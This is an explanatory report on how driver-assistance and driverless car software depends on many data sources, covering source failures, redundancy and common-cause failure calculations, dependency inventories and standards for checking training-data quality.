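# Data dependence in automotive AI: the risks of relying on many data sources and how to design against them

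## What data a car's AI uses

Automotive AI is the software, much of it built from machine-learning models, that helps a person drive a car or drives it without a human driver. Engineers cannot write out by hand what every pedestrian looks like or how a cyclist tends to turn, so they train models on large collections of recorded driving. The car then feeds those models new measurements as it moves. It therefore depends on data from many suppliers, both during development and on the road. A *data source* is anything that supplies data to a vehicle or its developers, such as a camera, a map company, a firm that labels images, a weather service, or an employee in a distant office.

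Any of these can be wrong, late or missing, and a developer who wants to put the car on public roads has to argue that it stays acceptably safe when that happens. Engineers call this structured argument and its supporting evidence a *safety case*. It has to start by identifying which data the car uses and what the car uses it for.

### A junction in the rain

An imaginary car approaches traffic lights in steady rain at 50 kilometres an hour, or about 14 metres a second. Its parts resemble those of real systems.

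A car's AI first needs to know where the car is. A satellite receiver gives a rough position, inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and wheel sensors count turns so that the software can calculate speed and distance, though a wheel that slips on wet paint makes the count inaccurate. Satellite signals can weaken, so cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, also match live sensor data against a detailed map that the company made beforehand. The map includes facts that the sensors may miss, such as a stop sign facing another car that is about to cross the junction (Waymo, 2020).

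*Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for an early version of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, describes how the software combines camera images with a map, the car's position and recent readings to identify a traffic light's color. The software looks up the junction in the map, which stores the light as four corner points in three dimensions. It uses the car's position and the calibration (the measured position and angle of each camera) to compute where those points should appear in the image. It chooses between a telephoto and a wide-angle camera, taking the longest lens that still has all the lights in view, and discards images whose time stamps do not fit. One neural network searches for the light around the predicted spot, and a second gives probabilities for red, yellow, green and black. Finally, the software checks the result against recent readings. In the sequence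 Apollo uses, yellow cannot follow red, so if the software detects yellow after red, it keeps treating the light as red until it detects green.

Reading the colour of one traffic light therefore depends on a map, a position, a calibration, a clock, a camera and two trained models. Apollo's developers made the search area larger than the light because the predicted spot is "not completely reliable". Autoware, an open-source system in current use, similarly allows for vertical camera shake, by default one degree in total. At 100 metres, one degree spans about 1.7 metres, so a slightly bent camera bracket could move the search area off the light altogether.

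Lidar measures the shape and distance of objects such as kerbs, cars and pedestrians by timing reflected laser pulses. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works in rain. Microphones pick up sirens. Software combines the sensors' data into one estimate of the car's surroundings, a step called *sensor fusion*. Waymo (2026) uses all of these sensors, along with cleaning systems for the cameras, and describes lidar and radar as the backup when weather limits a camera's view.

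A car with cameras, lidar and radar may have three ways to detect a lorry but only one, the camera, to tell a red light from a green one. In their survey *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that cameras remain the dominant sensor for signs and signals, with lidar and radar usually in an auxiliary role.

Some data comes from outside the car. A weather alert, for example, may lead the operator to restrict service. The cars also produce weather data. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes each vehicle as a "mobile weather station" that shares its data with the rest of the fleet in its city. If the software cannot resolve something at a junction, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, it can send a question to *remote assistance*, staff outside the vehicle who answer its questions or suggest a path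 while the vehicle does the driving.

### Development data and runtime data

All of the above is *runtime data*, which the car uses while it is driving. This includes the map, even if surveyors made it a year earlier. Developers use *development data* to train, tune and test each model before they release it. The network that finds the traffic light learned from images in which people had drawn a box round each signal and noted its state. A network that finds pedestrians may have learned from nuScenes, a public research collection of 1,000 driving scenes recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. To predict what the cyclist will do, Waymo draws on more than 200 million miles of real driving and 20 billion in simulation.

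A fault in development data affects every vehicle that runs the model. Zhao and colleagues list rare arrow and flashing signals among the unsolved problems of traffic-light recognition. If labellers marked flashing yellow as steady yellow, every car with that model would make the same error at every flashing yellow light, in any weather. A fault in runtime data occurs at a particular place and time, for example when one car's lens is dirty one evening.

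Waymo's problems with school buses in Austin, Texas, involved both a fleet-wide fault and an error that affected a single car. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software, after reports of its cars passing buses that had stopped for children. All of those vehicles needed the update, whether or not training data had caused the fault. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, one car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to remote assistance about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. That answer affected only the one car. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has yet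 to determine the cause.

*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who changed it and what people made from it. Without that record, a team that discovers a bad batch of labels cannot tell which models were trained on them. *Data drift* is a change over time in the data a model receives compared with its training data, such as when a city replaces its traffic signals with a new design.

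### Who takes over when data fails

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Up to Level 2, the car offers *driver assistance*. It may steer and brake, but according to a handout by PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, the person is driving and must constantly supervise. At Level 3, the system drives and the person must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody in the car has to take over. *Levels of Automation*, from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the contrast as "you drive, you monitor" against "system drives, you ride". A Level 4 system works only within its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its developers designed it for.

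Suppose rain on the camera lens hides a traffic light. In a Level 2 car, the driver looks up, sees red and brakes. The driver is in effect another data source, independent of the car's sensors and software, but only while paying attention. A Level 3 driver may not be looking, and is asked to take over only if the software detects the problem. A driverless car needs a *fallback*, which is whatever the vehicle does when a source or function it normally uses is unavailable. The fallback often ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state for when the vehicle cannot continue its trip safely. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), a letter from the head of government relations at the driverless truck company Aurora, says that if remote staff do not respond, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*,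 from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that such plans assume the vehicle can get off the road without the guidance it has just failed to obtain.

### Good data and failed sources

Whether data is good depends on the task. Zhou, Chen and Sha (2025), in *A Novel Multi-layer Task-centric and Data Quality Framework for Autonomous Driving*, define seven dimensions of quality, of which these five matter most at the junction. (Accuracy is their "correctness".)

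| Dimension | Meaning | At the wet junction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Values and labels match the real world | Lidar puts the stopped car 20 metres ahead, and it is 20 metres ahead |
| Completeness | Everything the task needs is present | Every pedestrian in the training images has a label, including those under umbrellas |
| Consistency | Sources agree with one another, and over time | The camera and a roadside transmitter give the same colour |
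| Timeliness | Data arrives, and the software processes it, before the deadline | The car receives the change to red while it can still stop |
| Relevance | Data bears on the task in hand | The colour belongs to the light for the car's own lane |

It is hard to determine which traffic light is relevant to the car. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) reviews the usual methods. Rules such as "take the largest and topmost light" often fail at complex junctions, and finding the light from a map works less well when the car's estimated position is slightly off. Timeliness is easier to quantify. By default, Autoware accepts a camera reading of a traffic light for up to one second and a message from an external system for up to five. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 14 metres in one second and 69 in five. Five seconds is also longer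 than many yellow phases, so a message that was accurate when sent could still count as a valid green after the light has turned red.

A *source failure* occurs when a source is missing, late, wrong, altered or withdrawn. When mud covers the lens, the camera's view of the light is missing. The five-second-old green is late. The answer "No" in Austin was wrong. A source is altered when somebody changes it, whether or not they mean harm. Zhao and colleagues list a study in which researchers attacked traffic-light detectors with printed patches, but a supplier that recalibrates a sensor has also altered a source. A source is withdrawn when its supplier stops providing it, for instance because a map contract ends.

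Software can detect missing data fairly easily. A *silent failure*, in which data keeps arriving and looks valid but is wrong, is worse. The Austin answer had the right format and fitted the question, and nothing in it showed that it was false.

### What another source adds

Engineers compensate for a weak source with *redundancy*, which means having more than one way to obtain the same information or perform the same function. *Diversity* is redundancy whose parts work differently, which is better still because they are less likely to fail together. For example, adding a radar helps more than adding a second camera behind the same wet windscreen. Zhou and colleagues cite work in which adding radar or lidar to cameras at night or in fog, rain or snow raised detection scores by up to 29%. Redundancy fails when one event disables several supposedly separate sources at once, which is called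 a *common-cause failure*. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) discusses one such event, the power cut that put out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025.

When two sources disagree, the software needs a rule for handling the conflict. Autoware can combine the camera's reading of a traffic light with a signal from an external system. It has an optional check, off by default, for whether the two match. With the check on, the result is red if both sources give red. If one gives red and the other green, or if only one gives a colour, the result is "unknown".

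Suppose, using invented figures, that the camera gives no reading 1% of the time and the external signal is independently absent 5% of the time. If the car requires the two sources to match, it lacks a usable colour at least 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 of the time, or about 6%, which is six times as often as with the camera alone. A rule that accepted whichever source was available would reduce this to 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%, but the car could not check a wrong green when only one source was present. With the same hardware, whether the second source makes the car safer depends on the rule and on what the car does when the colour is "unknown".

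Extra data can also hurt performance during development. In *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026) took images from cameras with overlapping views, removed duplicate labels of the same object and trained a standard detector on what remained. The detection score rose from 0.66 to 0.70 out of 1 in the overlap that gained most, rose by 0.02 or 0.03 in two others, and did not change in the rest. These gains are small, come from only 404 frames and concern training labels, so they do not justify removing a camera from the car.

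### "Changing anything changes everything"

Much of the engineering thinking about data dependence goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Google. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work that building software quickly creates later. The paper argued that depending on data builds up this debt just as depending on other people's code does, but that data dependence is harder to detect because compilers can trace the code a program relies on, while tools that do this for data were far less common.

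A model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can change how the model uses all the others. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls this principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, suppose a model estimates the distance to a car waiting at a light from a camera and a radar, each typically 2 metres out, and training gives them equal weight. The manufacturer then fits a better radar, typically 1 metre out, and retrains the model. If the model weights each source by the inverse of its squared error, the radar's share rises to 80% and the camera's falls to 20%, even though the camera is the same. The estimate usually improves. But if a fault makes the radar read 5 metres too long, the estimate is now 4 metres out, compared with 2.5 metres under the old model, so earlier tests of how the car copes with a radar fault are out of date.

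Improving an input can do harm even if the model isn't retrained. Sculley and colleagues describe an input that was miscalibrated when the model learned from it. Suppose the original radar read 1 metre short, and the equal-weight model learned to add half a metre to its estimate. If the supplier then corrects the radar, the model still adds the half metre, so it overestimates every distance by that amount and the car brakes late.

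They suggest keeping a frozen copy of the input and using it until somebody has vetted the new version. They concede that frozen copies go stale. That may be tolerable for a radar calibration, but a frozen map of a junction whose lanes have moved is a hazard.

They also warn about inputs that add little and stay in the system out of habit. An old map feed might remain after a better one has replaced it, and the model might still rely on it in a few towns when the supplier switches it off. They advise regularly testing the model with each input left out in turn, and removing the ones it does not need. The paper draws on experience of running machine-learning systems, not on experiments or work with cars. This advice needs care on the road, because a radar may add almost nothing to average accuracy over a year of mostly dry driving and still be the sensor that detects a stopped lorry in heavy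 spray.

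## Listing the sources and calculating the effect of losing them

An engineer who wants to know whether a car can do without its radar or its map first needs a *dependency inventory*, a list of every data source the car uses. Each source gets a row with enough detail to work out what happens when it fails. Some sources, such as a clock signal or a set of labels that a contractor finished three years ago, are easy to miss because they never appear on a parts list.

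### One row for each source

This example covers six sources for the imaginary car at the wet junction, still travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. The entries are illustrative.

| Source | Owner | Functions that use it | Maximum tolerable age | How it fails | Is the failure visible? | What replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephoto camera | Perception team | Traffic-light colour, signs, pedestrians | 0.2 seconds | Rain or glare; an old image repeats | Rain and glare usually; a repeated image only if software checks for it | Wide-angle camera, at shorter range |
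| Lidar | Perception team | Shape and distance of objects; position on the map | 0.2 seconds | Dirty window; a knock moves the mounting | Dirt usually; a small misalignment rarely | Radar and cameras, at lower speed |
| Satellite receiver | Positioning team | Rough position; time for the car's clock | 1 second | Buildings block or reflect signals; wrong time | Blocked signals yes; reflected signals often not | Wheel and inertial sensors, then matching lidar to the map |
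| Detailed map | Map team and outside supplier | Finding lights, lanes and stop lines | 1 day after a reported road change | Out of date; supplier ends the contract | An old map only if sensors contradict it | Another route, or no service on that road |
| Remote assistance | Operations team | Unclear scenes, such as police directing traffic | 5 seconds after the question | Lost connection; slow or wrong answer | A wrong answer is not | The car stops somewhere safe |
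| Labelled traffic-light images | Data team and labelling firm | Training and testing the traffic-light models | Until a city changes its signals | Wrong labels; missing types of signal | Rarely | Nothing on the road; the team must relabel and retrain |

The owner is the team that must keep track of a supplier's changes and can take the car out of service. For live sensors, the maximum age is the error a function can tolerate divided by the speed at which the measured thing can change. If a pedestrian can step out at 2 metres a second and the planning software can tolerate an error of 0.4 metres, the data can be at most 0.2 seconds old. The table gives an event for labels because they don't expire on a date.

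Published lists of faults are a good starting point for the "how it fails" column. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) sort camera, lidar and radar faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these, such as a cracked lens that lets in moisture. They also released software that adds 94 kinds of fault to recorded driving data. One delays the data by up to eight frames, which is 0.8 seconds for the camera and lidar they used and 2 seconds for the radar. The car at the junction would travel 11 metres and 28 metres in those times. The collection is useful for identifying possible faults but not for estimating how often they occur or how severe they are, because its severity settings do not come from measurements of damaged sensors.

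Teams are most likely to get the visibility column wrong. Possenti and colleagues point out that a calibration fault can shift a sensor's measurements "while each sensor still appears healthy". If a knock turns the lidar by one degree, a pedestrian 50 metres ahead appears about 0.9 metres to one side, which could make someone in the lane appear to be on the kerb.

How easily a failure is noticed also affects how long it lasts. If the lidar stops once a year and restarts after ten minutes, it is unavailable for 0.002% of the year. If it also goes out of alignment once a year, and mechanics find this only at a monthly check, it stays misaligned for 15 days on average, or 4% of the year.

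### Working up from a fault and down from an accident

*Failure mode and effects analysis* starts with one way a source can fail and traces the consequences up through the system. The glossary in *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) defines a *fault* as a potential root cause and a *failure* as a departure from what the system should do. For the camera row, one failure mode is that the camera keeps repeating an old image. The traffic-light software keeps detecting green after the light has turned red, and the car enters the junction. The team then looks for a safeguard. Checking time stamps would not catch this fault if the camera put a new stamp on the old image, so the team might also check whether the picture itself changes.

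A *fault tree* starts from an event the team wants to prevent, such as "the car has no usable colour for the light", and works down to its causes. It joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough to produce the event, and with an AND gate if all of them must occur together.

Each method covers gaps in the other. Failure mode and effects analysis usually takes one failure at a time and can overlook combinations. A fault tree finds combinations, but only for the top events that analysts thought to include. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. The method combines analysis from causes to effects with analysis from effects to causes. This combination is required by ISO 26262, the international standard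 on hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles.

### When the car needs every source

If a function needs all its sources, and their outages are independent, its availability is the product of theirs. For 20 sources that are each available 99.9% of the time:

0.999^20 = 0.980, or 98.0%

In a service that runs all day and night, one such source is unavailable for less than a minute and a half a day on average, but the function is unavailable for nearly half an hour. For the function to be available 99.9% of the time, each source would have to be available about 99.995% of the time, which allows about four seconds of outage a day.

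This result hardly depends on the outages being independent. The function would still be available 98.0% of the time if no two outages overlapped, and 99.9% of the time if they all coincided. A shared cause of outages therefore doesn't reduce the availability of a function that needs every source, and can even increase it.

Such chains are easy to miss because a single row can contain one. The camera's reading of a traffic light, for example, depends on seven items, including the map and the clock. If each is available 99.9% of the time, the reading is available only 99.3% of the time.

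### When one source can replace another

Suppose instead that either of two sources is enough and each is unavailable with probability q = 0.001. If they fail independently, the probability that both are missing is:

q² = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

That is about 30 seconds a year. Real sources often share some causes of failure, and a common way to include this is the *beta-factor method*, which *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes for digital control systems in nuclear power plants. Beta is the share of each source's failures that come from a cause that disables all of them together. In a simple version of the method, with beta at 5%:

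0.05q + (0.95q)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009 = 0.000051

The first term accounts for the shared cause, and the second is the chance that both sources fail separately at the same time. The total is about 27 minutes a year, roughly 50 times the result when failures are assumed to be independent.

A third source with the same shared cause changes the second term to (0.95q)³, which is almost zero, but doesn't change the first term, so the car still has no source for about 26 minutes a year. Halving the shared part to 2.5% would cut the total to about 14 minutes. The money for a third sensor may therefore be better spent on a separate power supply for one of the existing two.

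Many systems need more than one of their sources to work, but not all of them. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example in which a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. They estimate each sensor's probability of a miss as (misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2), because no finite test can show that a sensor never fails. This gives roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss is about 0.000011. Without assuming independence, reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters, or 100 times as many.

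Suppose we add to their example a shared cause that makes two of the sensors miss together once in 10,000 encounters. The system's failure probability rises to about 0.00011, ten times the earlier figure. There is a 90% chance that this shared failure would never appear in the 1,000 test encounters. The saving in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, and the smaller test is unlikely to reveal whether they do.

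### Where sharing hides

Suppose the car can get a traffic light's colour from either its camera or a radio transmitter at the junction. The camera reading needs the seven items above, so it is missing about 0.7% of the time. The radio signal needs a transmitter, a receiver, the map (to match the signal to the car's lane) and the clock (to reject old messages). If each of these four is missing 0.1% of the time, the radio reading is missing about 0.4% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.0028%.

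But the map and the clock are in both branches, and losing either one removes both colours. The correct figure is about 0.002, some 70 times higher. A fault tree gives this result only if the engineer enters the map as the same event in both branches, because software cannot make that link itself. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes a tool that builds and evaluates fault trees. The user defines each common cause and the faults it triggers, and the tool treats all other faults as independent, so a shared cause that nobody has entered has no effect on the result.

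Supply chains can hide the same problem. A manufacturer may buy a detailed map from one company and a navigation map from another, and use each to check the other. If both companies licensed the same survey, and the city has since moved a stop line, the maps will agree on the wrong position. The inventory would list two suppliers in the owner column but not their shared source.

Sources inside the car can also fail together if they share a power supply or a clock. Manufacturers used to give each function its own small computer, and *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026) puts the number at over 100 in the most advanced cars. Newer *zonal* designs have one controller for each physical area of the car, which shortens the wiring and simplifies power distribution but may leave the front camera, radar and lidar on one controller and one power supply.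 In the example inventory, the satellite receiver sets the clock, and the backup for satellite positioning is matching lidar to the map. If the lidar takes its time stamps from that clock, a wrong satellite time could corrupt both positioning methods.

Shared training data is harder to trace, because two models can run on separate computers and still have learned from the same mistaken labels. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) simulated models working side by side and found a substantial risk of simultaneous errors, particularly when the models shared algorithms, training datasets or foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt). In the BMW example, developers train the radar, lidar and camera models on independent datasets and check the training tools the models share. Separate datasets would not prevent a shared error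 if the labelling teams all followed a manual that left out, for example, people in wheelchairs.

Bad weather can degrade several sources at once, even if they share no parts or suppliers. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) set a target of one accident per billion hours from failures including sensing errors, and relied on the errors of different sensing systems being approximately independent. It acknowledged that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but argued that the errors differ in kind, because a camera tends to miss objects in bad weather while lidar may report objects that are not there. This only partly solves the problem, since fog and rain also shorten lidar's range and thin out its measurements, so both sensors can miss the same car. Rain also makes the road slippery, and Werling and colleagues note that the car then detects obstacles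 later just when it needs more distance to stop.

### Searching for shared causes

A common-cause failure occurs when something goes wrong and a *coupling factor*, a connection or similarity between components, lets it affect several of them. Searching for coupling factors is usually easier than imagining every possible fault. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components by shared features such as mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An automotive team can sort its inventory the same way. For example, the camera and the lidar share a maintenance coupling factor if the same garage calibrates both with the same target board.

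Each row of the inventory also needs to list what the source itself depends on. The team traces each source back through its power, clock, network, software, supplier and training data, then through the supplier's own suppliers, until it can go no further or finds the same name twice. *Deployment Calculation and Analysis for a Fail-Operational Automotive Platform* (2014) uses the term *fault-containment region* for a set of subsystems that share a resource and that a single fault can affect. Two sensors in the same region provide no redundancy against that fault.

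ISO 26262 makes this search a formal step, called *dependent failure analysis*, when a safety argument relies on parts of a system being independent. The analysis covers common-cause failures and *cascading failures*, in which one part's failure makes another fail, as when a faulty radar floods the network and delays the camera's images. An annex to Part 9 of the standard lists kinds of coupling to look for, including shared resources, shared information inputs, identical components and the environment. For each one that applies, the team removes the coupling, adds a safeguard or explains why the coupling is harmless.

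A team that applies only ISO 26262 can miss hazards caused by weather. That standard covers malfunctions, while its companion, ISO 21448, covers hazards from the limits of equipment that is working as designed. In the classification by Possenti and colleagues, hardware, calibration and software faults fall mainly under ISO 26262 and environmental ones under ISO 21448, with combined faults in between. If separate teams apply the two standards, both may overlook a combined fault, such as a slightly misaligned lidar in fog. Sharing one inventory makes this less likely.

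Recorded data can reveal dependence that nobody predicted, provided the team compares both sources' errors at the same moments. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) shows why summarizing each source's errors separately is not enough. Two sensors that typically err in the same direction may still be independent, while the errors of two sensors may rise and fall together even when they point in perpendicular directions.

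### How large is the shared part?

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) made this kind of paired comparison in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the nuScenes driving dataset and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Within 10 metres of the car, the camera detector missed 18.7% of objects and the lidar detector missed 15.6%. If these errors were independent, both detectors would have missed the same object 2.9% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, nearly twice as often.

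These are research detectors, so their miss rates are a poor guide to those of a production car. The excess matters more. Some objects are probably harder for any sensor to detect. Over all distances, 46% of the bicycles and 23% of the cars were missed by both detectors.

A few hard cases can make a calculation based on averages badly wrong. If two detectors each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in normal encounters but half of them in the hardest 1%, each misses about 0.6% overall. Assuming independence, both would miss the same pedestrian about 0.004% of the time. The actual figure is about 0.25%, even if their errors are independent within each group. Calculations of how far a car must drive in tests can rest on a similar assumption. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) follows an example in ISO 21448 and uses a Poisson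 distribution for unintended braking by an automatic emergency braking system. That model assumes that the events are independent and that their expected number grows in proportion to the distance driven. Errors that cluster in a few hard conditions, such as a week of fog, would not fit it.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how far neural networks' errors coincide. For two networks that each fail with a small probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they derive a probability of joint failure of about:

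ρp + p²

This is almost the beta-factor formula, with the correlation in place of the shared part. The networks tested classified handwritten letters and small photographs. Pairs trained on the same data had error correlations of 0.71 to 0.74, and training them on separate data reduced this to between 0.57 and 0.66. Changing a network's design or starting values made almost no difference. In another experiment, each of five networks was given views of three-dimensional digits from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25.

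These were small networks on toy tasks, with error rates far above anything acceptable in a car. The figures from Cao and colleagues give a correlation of about 0.16 within 10 metres, also at high error rates. The same correlations may not hold for failures that occur once in a thousand encounters. Still, all of them are well above 0.05, so the customary 5% is probably too low for two perception models. The results also suggest that using a different kind of sensor makes errors less correlated than using a different network does.

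Measuring the correlation well enough takes a lot of data. Suppose two models each fail once in a thousand cases, and a team wants them to fail together no more than once in a million. The correlation must then be no more than about 0.001. Confirming a value that small takes millions of cases, because the uncertainty in a measured correlation shrinks only with the square root of the number of cases. Testing the complete system directly would take about 3 million cases without a joint failure. Gottschalk and colleagues point out that proving the parts are independent therefore takes roughly as much data as the redundancy was supposed to save.

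Much of the estimate comes from judgement. One version of the beta-factor method calculates beta from several subfactors, which reliability engineers weight by importance. The estimate can be too high or too low, and the NRC warns that uncertainties in its own modelling may lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. A sensible check is to try beta at 1%, 5% and 20% and see whether the design is still acceptable. With q = 0.001, the results are about 0.000011, 0.000051 and 0.0002. If the design meets the target only with beta at 1%, the safety case needs strong evidence for using that value.

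### Silent failures

The formulas above treat a source as either present or missing. Werling and colleagues see this as a key weakness of fault trees, because a camera that detects a pedestrian at 30 metres instead of 60 has neither worked nor failed. Silent failures fit the formulas even less well, because a supplier's 99.9% availability figure may include hours when the data arrived but was wrong.

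Suppose each source in the earlier example also reports a non-existent obstacle 0.01% of the time, and the car brakes whenever any source reports an obstacle. Adding the third source reduces the time with no source available by about 0.0001 percentage points, but it increases the time in which the car may brake for nothing by up to 0.01 percentage points, roughly a hundred times as much. Requiring two sources to agree would prevent most of that braking, but the car would then not brake for a real obstacle that only one source detected.

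## Checking the quality of training and test data

Unlike a failed sensor, a wrong label in a training set cannot trigger a warning in the car. Teams therefore have to check development data for faults before they train a model, and again before they trust its test results.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) makes checking data part of safety engineering. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and sets out a *dataset lifecycle*, in which a team writes requirements for the data, designs the dataset, collects and labels it, verifies that it meets the requirements, validates that it suits its purpose, and maintains it. The team must analyse how flaws in the data could make the AI breach a safety requirement, specify countermeasures, and link each data requirement to the safety requirements behind it. ISO explains in the introduction that uses of AI vary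 too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements. Each developer therefore has to set and justify its own figures, such as the minimum number of images and the maximum number of wrong labels.

### From driving conditions to data requirements

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, works through an example in which a model finds road signs in the UK. It starts with how many stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and the distance the car needs to brake comfortably. From these it derives a requirement that the model detect a stop sign in 95% of video frames when the sign is within 80 metres. It then combines this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors into one target, a *mean average precision* (mAP) of at least 0.90.

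To calculate this score, testers compare the boxes a model draws with the labelled boxes. Precision is the share of the model's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of labelled objects it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence scores usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarises precision across all levels of recall, and mAP is its mean over all object classes. In the common version *mAP50*, a box counts as right if the area it shares with the labelled box is at least 50% of the area the two cover together. A box 100 pixels wide can therefore be 33 pixels too far to one side and still count as right.

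Because mAP combines several kinds of error, accurately drawn boxes could offset missed signs in the score. The developer has to show that an mAP of 0.90 is high enough to satisfy all three original limits.

Hawkins derives requirements for the data from this score and from the operational design domain. The images must resemble those from the car's own camera and contain UK signs. Boxes must enclose the whole sign, even if a branch hides part of it. Each type of sign needs the same number of samples, and the data must include every viable combination of six conditions. Rain, fog and glare have four levels each, while ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign have three, which gives:

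4³ × 3³ = 1,728 combinations

Hawkins's dataset has 43 classes of sign, so one image of each class in each combination of conditions would take 74,304 images, and the dataset has about 52,000. Some combinations are not viable, such as strong glare in thick fog, but even if half were impossible, 100 images of each of the rest would take 3.7 million. A smaller set could cover every pair of conditions, such as heavy rain with a damaged sign, with fewer than 20 well-chosen images per class, but it can miss combinations of three, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Hawkins includes that combination in his final test data, along with others that are especially hard for human drivers or for earlier automated vehicles.

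*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) offers a more systematic way to find such gaps. Analysts apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the planned dataset. For example, "no" might lead them to ask what happens if the dataset has no pedestrians at night. The paper also turns requirements into tests that a computer can run. One test requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 annotated fails. However, 10,000 annotated images of an empty motorway would pass, so the developer still has to set minimum numbers for each condition that matters.

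The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality for machine learning in any industry. *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML) — Part 2* (ISO, 2024) lists characteristics to measure, including accuracy, completeness, balance, diversity and representativeness. Part 3 (ISO, 2024) sets requirements for managing data quality but defines no detailed process, methods or metrics. Part 4 provides a process framework, and Part 5 (ISO, 2025) is for senior managers who direct data policy.

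*Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (Jung, Restat and colleagues, 2026) states that organisations hardly use the measures in the series because it leaves open how to calculate them. One measure is the share of values that are "syntactically accurate", but the standard gives no method for deciding which values are. Jung and colleagues wrote software for 20 of the measures, which works on tables and learns from a clean sample what valid data looks like. A check of this kind could catch a misspelt colour in a table of traffic-light labels, but without the image it could not detect that someone had labelled a red light green.

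The series' definition of quality also limits what conformity can prove. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) quotes the definition, under which data has quality if it fulfils "the organization's data requirements for a specific context". If the organization doesn't set a requirement to include people in wheelchairs, a dataset that leaves them out can still meet the definition.

### Gaps in coverage

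A detector that was not trained on a type of object may assign it to the most similar class it was trained on or treat it as background. Zhu, Lin and Wu (2026), in *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes*, point out that well-known driving datasets do not cover electric tricycles, low-speed four-wheeled mobility vehicles and roadside stalls, which are all common on rural roads in China. They collected 4,720 images and labelled 14 classes of object. Most of the detectors they trained could identify the distinctive local vehicles, but stalls and railings remained difficult.

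Their dataset has gaps too. They filmed in one county, in February, between 11:30 and 17:20, along about 85 kilometres of road. A model trained on it therefore gets no examples of night driving or of summer crops beside the road.

Teams sometimes fill gaps in the data by changing the classes. Hawkins had too few images of some wildlife warning signs, so he merged them into one class. This satisfies the balance requirement, but the model can no longer distinguish a deer sign from a toad sign. Merging wildlife signs is probably harmless, but merging speed limit signs would not be.

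### Mixing datasets from different places and sensors

Another way to fill a gap is to borrow data, as Hawkins does by using images from German roads and removing signs that do not exist in the UK. The remaining images still lack many British signs, because the collection has only 43 classes and UK regulations define far more. The same sign can also have different meanings in the two countries. A "50" sign means 50 kilometres an hour in Germany but 50 miles an hour (80 kilometres an hour) in the UK. If the borrowed label records kilometres, the car will drive at 31 miles an hour on a 50-mile-an-hour road.

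Mixing sensors can make a model less dependent on any one sensor's quirks. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Sanchez and others in which lidar detectors trained on a single dataset performed poorly on unfamiliar data. Training on several datasets improved that performance by more than 10%.

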